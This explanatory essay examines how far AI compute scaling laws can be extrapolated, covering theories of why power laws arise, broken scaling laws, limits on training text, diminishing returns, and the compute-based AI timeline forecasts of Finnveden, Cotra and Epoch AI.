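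## How far can a compute trend be extrapolated?

Researchers have observed smooth curves over a wide range of compute, but predictions made before the results were known cover a much narrower range. Kaplan and colleagues reported some trends that covered more than seven orders of magnitude, but they fitted them to existing results. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss covered four orders, and published forecasts of test scores have covered between one and four. Some forecasts of human-level AI extend the same curves by ten orders or more, into a range that nobody has measured.

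### Two curves that fit the same data

A good fit over three orders of magnitude is weak evidence about the next five. Let x be compute relative to the smallest training run, and compare a pure power law with one that has a floor:

Pure power law: loss = 3x^−0.05
Power law with a floor: loss = 1.64 + 1.36x^−0.15

| Relative compute (x) | Pure power law | With a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
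| 10 | 2.67 | 2.60 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 2.32 |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| 10,000 | 1.89 | 1.98 |
| 1 million | 1.50 | 1.81 |
| 100 million | 1.19 | 1.73 |

Up to x = 1,000, the curves differ by at most about 3%. Careful measurements could detect that, but lowering the 3 in the pure power law to 2.96 brings the largest gap below 2%. Beyond about x = 180,000, the pure power law predicts losses that are impossible if the floor is real. If compute grows 4.2-fold a year, x reaches 1,000 in less than five years and 100 million in about 13.

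The curves resemble the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues and of Hoffmann and colleagues. The real loss floor is uncertain; the original Chinchilla fit gives 1.69 and the corrected fit gives 1.82.

### Why power laws arise

A theory of why loss follows a power law might also predict where the law stops. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) offers a geometric explanation of the power law. A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, but the lists for real data lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. The network divides this surface into small cells and makes a simple approximation within each.

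Suppose the surface is a unit cube with d dimensions, and N parameters divide it into N cells of width s. Then N = s^−d. If the network uses a linear approximation in each cell, its error is proportional to s². The loss is roughly the square of the error, so it is proportional to s⁴, which equals N^(−4/d). The exponent is therefore 4/d, so the loss falls more slowly with model size when the task has more dimensions.

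For language models, Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.076, which implies about 53 dimensions. Halving the width of the cells would then take 2^53 (about 9 × 10^15) times as many parameters. A billion times as many parameters would make the cells only about a third narrower. Sharma and Kaplan think the law holds over such a long range because the network's resolution changes so little that there is no reason for the loss to change suddenly.

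The theory did well on artificial tasks with a controlled number of dimensions, but worse on language. At least 90 dimensions were measured inside GPT-type models, which would give an exponent of about 0.044. That is far from the measured exponent, but it doesn't refute the theory, because 4/d, where d is the number of dimensions, is only a lower bound when the task has a simple structure.

Sharma and Kaplan list several ways the law could end. The model may start to overfit, learning accidental details of its training data that don't help on new text. The loss may approach its floor. Or the surface may be slightly thick, so that very large models have to start dividing an extra dimension and improve at a different rate. Sharma and Kaplan predict that the logarithm of the largest model size at which the law holds grows in proportion to d. This helps explain why the law holds over a long range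 for language, but it doesn't give the size at which that range ends.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the theory to the amount of data. They distinguish two kinds of scaling, each of which can apply to data or to model size, making four regimes. In resolution-limited scaling, one resource is effectively unlimited while the other grows, and the exponent depends on the dimension of the data. In variance-limited scaling, one resource stays fixed while the other becomes very large, and the loss approaches a limit set by the fixed resource. The distance from that limit shrinks in proportion to 1/D as the amount of data D grows, or to 1/width as the network grows, whatever the task. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) objects to the word "regimes" because both kinds of exponent are present at once in the linear models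 it analyzes, one for the scarce resource and the other for the abundant one.

A curve measured while data and model size grew together doesn't apply once one of them stops growing. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the variance-limited case as less relevant while developers keep increasing both, but mentions scarce data as an exception.

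Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer a very different explanation. They suppose that predicting text takes a huge number of separate skills or facts, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a quantum or lacks it. If the k-th most useful quantum helps on a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1), and a model learns quanta in order of usefulness, then after it has learned the first n, the shares for the remaining quanta add up to an amount proportional to n^−α. The loss above the floor therefore follows a power law, even though the model learns each quantum all at once.

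If every quantum takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the exponent for model size is α. If the model needs a minimum number of examples to learn each quantum, rarer quanta require a larger dataset, and the exponent for data is α/(α+1).

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned most subtasks abruptly, at different scales, but the average loss fell smoothly. This supports the idea that smooth averages can hide jumps in individual skills. It also shows one way a scaling law can end, since the loss can't fall further once a network has learned all 500 subtasks.

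The evidence from real language models is mixed. In the Pythia family, the loss of the six smaller models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, but the seventh and largest model didn't fit it, and the researchers left it out of the estimate. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by how a small model seemed to predict them. The theory implies that the group sizes should fall off with a slope of −1.08. The researchers measured a slope of about −1.24 and put its uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

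The Chinchilla fits provide another check on the predicted link between the exponents. Hoffmann and colleagues' model-size exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, and they measured 0.28. In the corrected fit, the implied data exponent is 0.26 and the measured one is 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model also usually predicts too small an exponent for the number of training steps.

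Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast when a model will gain an ability by estimating how often that ability would help predict the training text, but nobody knows how to make the estimate for an ability like writing a good research paper. All of these theories allow a power law to continue for a long time and then end, and none gives the amount of compute at which a language model's curve will bend. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) adds that it is unclear how well such theories apply to large language models.

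### Curves with breaks

A forecaster can instead allow for bends in the curve without explaining them. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several power laws smoothly end to end. With one break, their formula is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

Here y is the performance measure, x is the scale, and a is the limit that y approaches. On logarithmic axes, the curve of y − a starts with a slope of −c₀ and changes near x = d₁ to a slope of −(c₀ + c₁). A smaller f₁ makes this change sharper. Each further break multiplies y − a by another factor of the same form, with three more constants. Unlike an ordinary power law, the formula can describe double descent, in which results get worse and then improve again as scale increases.

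Caballero and colleagues compared their broken neural scaling law with four simpler formulas, mostly with the amount of training data on the x-axis. Their formula made the best forecasts on 69% of 72 image tasks and 75% of 20 language tasks. No other formula was best on more than 14% of the tasks in either group. Because their formula can fit any smooth curve if it has enough breaks, a close fit is weak evidence for it, and these tests on larger, held-out runs are better evidence.

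They also found a limit to the formula. They trained small models to add four-digit numbers, using between 144 and 1,008 training examples, and the error began to fall much faster at about 415 examples. The formula predicted the rest of the curve only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. In a noiseless simulation, it still needed runs with about 415 examples, so even perfect measurements from before the change weren't enough to predict it.

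To see why from the formula, suppose a break adds 0.1 to the slope and we measure y at a tenth of the scale where the break happens. If the break is gradual (f₁ = 1), it has already lowered y − a by about 1%, which a good experiment might detect. If it is sharp (f₁ = 0.1), it has lowered y − a by about one part in a trillion.

A broken power law can therefore help once a bend has begun, but it can't rule out another sharp bend later. A trend's long history also gives little assurance that it will continue, since the trends in time horizons and in the Epoch Capabilities Index had both held for years before they steepened. Most extrapolations don't show this risk because they give a single best estimate with no range, as *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out.

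### Running out of text

One reason the trend could bend is that developers have increased training text along with compute, but the supply of text grows much more slowly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold a year.

When new text runs out, a developer can train on the same text again. Each pass through the data is called an epoch. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to measure how much repeated text helps. Training for four epochs was almost as good as training on the same amount of new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178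 billion different tokens.

They describe the declining value of repetition with a formula for effective data, D′:

D′ = U + U·R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Putting D′ in place of D in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula then gives a prediction of the loss. (They correct excess parameters in a similar way.)

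| Epochs | Equivalent amount of new text | Average value of a token read, relative to new text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 U | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 U | 93% |
| 16 | 10.5 U | 66% |
| 40 | 14.9 U | 37% |
| 100 | 16.0 U | 16% |

The effective amount of text never exceeds 16 times the original, however many times it is repeated in training. If the best number of tokens grows as the square root of compute, four epochs are enough for 16 times more compute, which would delay a shortage of text by about two years at growth of 4.2 times a year. The maximum of 16 times the text would support roughly 256 times more compute and delay the shortage by about four years, but the last part of that growth would be very wasteful.

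The formula also assumes that another epoch never raises the loss. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens and found that after enough epochs the models overfitted and the loss began to rise. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen this too, but left most such runs out of their fit. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) reports the same conflict between the formula and practice.

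Kim and colleagues largely fixed the overfitting with weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters toward zero during training and so discourages memorization. The best value for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, loss fell steadily as models grew, following the curve 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is in billions of parameters. The exponent is three times Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.34, but the curve levels off at 3.43, which is the behavior one would expect when data is fixed and size is not. (Bahri and colleagues' theory would give an exponent nearer 0.5 for a deep network that grows in width, so the match is only rough.)

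Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. Three models with 300 million parameters each, averaged this way, reached a lower loss than the curve predicts for a single model of any size. The full method would need about a fifth as much data as ordinary training to reach the same loss. One small model trained to imitate eight kept most of the benefit.

So scarce text needn't stop progress, since a developer with plenty of compute can use some of it to make up for limited data. But 200 million tokens is 1/75,000 of what Meta used to train Llama 3-8B, and the claim that the savings continue at larger scales is itself an extrapolation. There is probably also a limit to how much data compute can replace. In a 2026 derivation based on the quantization model, *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* assumes that repeating the same text in training adds no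 new rare skills, so a model can't learn skills that the text doesn't contain.

The curve of loss against compute depends on how much of the training text is new. A curve fitted to models trained on each text only once would predict too low a loss for a model trained with the same compute for forty epochs.

### The argument from diminishing returns

Even if the curve never bends, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute at Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord argues that people have mistaken this law's impressive regularity for good news, although the returns it describes are very poor. Progress looked fast because companies increased their spending so quickly, and it should slow when they can't keep doing so. In 2026, Ord expected that the compute used for reinforcement learning could grow perhaps tenfold before it matched pretraining,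 and another tenfold after that. It is too early to judge his prediction of an appreciable slowdown from 2027.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the relationship between compute and performance is unstable, because small recent models keep overtaking large older ones. Meta's Llama 3-8B, for example, outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters and took about five times as much compute to train. Hooker concludes that better data, better algorithms and better use of models after training now improve performance more than added size does.

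Such examples are good evidence against treating raw compute as a measure of capability across years, but weaker evidence that returns to compute are falling. A better method can lower the compute needed for a given result and still improve a great deal with more compute, as the transformer did compared with the LSTM.

The main reply to Ord is that loss is a misleading unit. Ten times the compute lowers the total loss of a model like Chinchilla by only 3% or 4%, but Whitfill and colleagues found that the same increase makes the time horizon about 2.8 times longer within a model family. Much of what people want from a model, such as getting a step of a proof right, seems to depend on the last few percent of the loss. Halving the loss may not be a sensible goal, because the irreducible loss is more than half the total loss of any good model.

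The other reply is that a millionfold increase is not absurd in this field. Training compute grew by about that much between 2014 and 2023, and at 4.2 times a year it would do so again in under ten years. But anyone who makes this reply grants Ord's central point that the trend depends on exponential growth in the input. In a 2023 forecasting model, Epoch AI assumed that no training run would ever cost more than a small share of world output, and guessed that the limit was between 0.014% and 1.5%. On its figures, that is between $16 billion and $1.7 trillion, or 260 to 28,000 times its estimate for the largest run of 2023. Higher spending could therefore increase compute by roughly two and a half to four and a half orders of magnitude beyond 2023, and the rest of a millionfold increase would have to come from cheaper computation.

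Ord is probably right that growth in compute will slow at some point, and that progress will slow with it unless methods improve faster. The exponent of the loss curve doesn't show when that will happen or how much it will matter, because a forecaster also needs to know how loss relates to capability.

### Did pretraining stall?

In November 2024, several news organizations reported that the leading companies' newest models had improved less than expected. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He later described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling that was giving way to an age of research, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

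GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was the best public test of whether the compute trend would continue. It had about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute and no reasoning training. It did at least as well as the Llama 3 trend predicted, so that comparison doesn't show a stall, even though many users found the model disappointing and it was very expensive.

GPT-4.5 was disappointing mostly in comparison with o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model. In OpenAI's own results, GPT-4.5 scored 71% on GPQA Diamond, up from 54% for GPT-4o, and 37% on the 2024 AIME competition, up from 9%. These are large gains, but o3-mini scored 80% and 87% on the same tests.

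This test is limited partly because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training compute. If the true figure was well above ten times GPT-4's, the model did less well for its compute than it seems. GPT-4.5 also benefited from two years of improved methods, so scale doesn't explain all of its gain over GPT-4.

In results from 2026, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at about the same rate as before. The publication Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, although Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, still denies that scaling language models can lead to human-level AI. But these results can't settle the question about pretraining, because the models combine it with large amounts of reinforcement learning and inference. Without compute figures for the closed models, outsiders can't tell whether they lie above or below the old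 curve.

### Finnveden's extrapolation from GPT-3

In December 2020, Lukas Finnveden used the GPT-3 family to estimate how much compute a model would need to get nearly perfect scores on the benchmarks OpenAI had published. He rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as zero, averaged them within groups of similar tasks, and plotted the averages against the loss predicted by Kaplan and colleagues' law. He then extended straight lines and S-shaped curves toward the top score and converted the loss back into compute.

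Finnveden concluded that near-perfect scores would require at least about three orders of magnitude more compute, for a total of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He would have been somewhat surprised if a hundredfold increase were enough. He thought it more likely than not that five or six orders of magnitude would be enough if developers simply made the same kind of model larger.

GPT-4 used about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3. According to OpenAI's technical report, it scored 95% on HellaSwag and 96% on ARC-Challenge, where GPT-3 had scored 79% and 52%. Slightly less than a hundredfold increase in compute was therefore enough to produce surprising results on these two benchmarks.

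His weakest assumption was that the method would stay the same. Between the two models, developers adopted Hoffmann and colleagues' better division of compute, improved the training text and added fine-tuning, and some test questions may have leaked into the training data. The forecast was explicitly about scaling without such changes, so GPT-4 doesn't refute it. But GPT-4 shows that a forecast based on raw compute can be too low even when the curve continues smoothly, because new models rarely use the old method. Benchmark scores also turned out to be poor evidence on the larger question, since models with nearly perfect scores still couldn't do most jobs.

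### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, forecast when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with effects comparable to the industrial revolution. Cotra used the brain to estimate how much compute was needed, instead of extending a curve of test scores.

Cotra first estimated the brain's computation at around 10^15 operations per second, and assumed that a transformative model would need somewhat more than that to run. Cotra then estimated the compute needed to train it, using six anchors. The lowest starts from the computation in a human brain between birth and adulthood, about 10^24 FLOP, and the highest from all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution, about 10^41 FLOP. One in between is based on the size of the human genome. The other three use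 scaling laws to estimate how much data a brain-sized network needs, and differ in how long the model must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. Cotra gave each anchor a probability and compared the result with a projection of hardware prices, spending and algorithms. The median date for a transformative model was about 2050.

The weakest assumption is that we can estimate how much compute a very different system needs from the brain's computation. The anchors differ by 17 orders of magnitude, so the estimate depends largely on how we weight them, which is a matter of judgment. How long a model must wait for feedback is nearly as uncertain. Training takes far more compute if the model has to wait months to learn from each attempt than if it can learn from every token.

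Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, but Ho and colleagues later estimated a halving time of 8.4 months for language models. Over five years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 3 to 6 at Cotra's rate and by a factor of about 140 at the later estimate. If Ho and colleagues are right, this assumption alone led the projection to underestimate algorithmic progress by more than an order of magnitude over that period. In 2022, Cotra moved the median forecast to about 2040, partly because models trained on short tasks seemed likely to be enough.

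The anchors themselves are much harder to test. GPT-4 used about 20 times the compute of a human childhood, which is one of the anchors, without being transformative. But Cotra assumed that machines would learn less efficiently than children and gave that anchor little weight. The arrival of transformative AI at almost any date in the next few decades would be compatible with at least one of the other anchors.

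### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which Barnett and Besiroglu introduced in 2023, extrapolates Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula instead of using the brain as a reference point. It estimates how low the loss must be before a model's writing is practically indistinguishable from a human expert's. If a model could produce an entire scientific paper of that quality, it could presumably do the reasoning behind one.

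The part of the loss above the floor is the average evidence per token, in nats, that an ideal judge gains about whether a human or a model wrote a text. If it is 0.01 nats, the judge needs about 230 tokens to reach odds of ten to one, since ln 10 is about 2.3. Human judges are less perceptive, so the method multiplies the number of tokens by a "slowdown factor".

Epoch AI assumed that a transformative model must fool a human expert for between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, a range whose geometric mean is about 21,000. The median slowdown factor is 53, meaning that a human expert needs 53 times as many tokens as an ideal judge, so the ideal judge would need about 400. For the judge to need that many tokens to reach odds of ten to one, the model's loss must be within 0.006 of its floor. With Hoffmann and colleagues' coefficients, this takes about 2 × 10^34 FLOP, a billion times GPT-4's compute.

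Epoch AI treated such estimates as rough upper bounds, because there may be ways to automate research that need less compute than imitating human text perfectly. It therefore moved them closer to 10^25 FLOP by multiplying their distance from it, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7. It then projected spending, hardware and algorithms, and counted transformative AI as achieved when effective compute passed the requirement. This gave transformative AI a 57% probability by 2030 and 85% by 2050, with a median of 2029.

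Epoch AI acknowledges that the slowdown factor is perhaps the most subjective number in the model. It came from a poll of its staff, with 70% of the probability between about 10 and 290. Because the reducible loss falls only as C^−0.154, the required compute is proportional to the slowdown factor raised to the power −6.5. The required compute therefore differs by a factor of about 4 billion between the two ends of the range.

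The forecast also requires the loss to be within 0.006 of the floor, but the original and corrected fits differ on the floor's height by 0.12, or 20 times that margin. Using the corrected coefficients in the calculation above lowers the compute requirement from 2 × 10^34 to about 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Both figures are little more than guesses, because they extend a formula at least eight orders of magnitude beyond Chinchilla, the largest model in the original study. The differences between the table's two curves at the high end are small compared with this uncertainty.

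The median date hasn't arrived, so the headline forecast can't be scored yet. The forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, and that year ended without it. Since the forecast was made, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have improved models' research abilities without making their text harder to distinguish from a person's, and the Direct Approach has no variable for either. This fits Epoch AI's view that the compute requirement is an upper bound, but it also means that a lab could reach the capability while its models' loss was still far above the threshold. Epoch AI warned that the output illustrates what an extrapolation implies and is not its overall view of when transformative AI will arrive.
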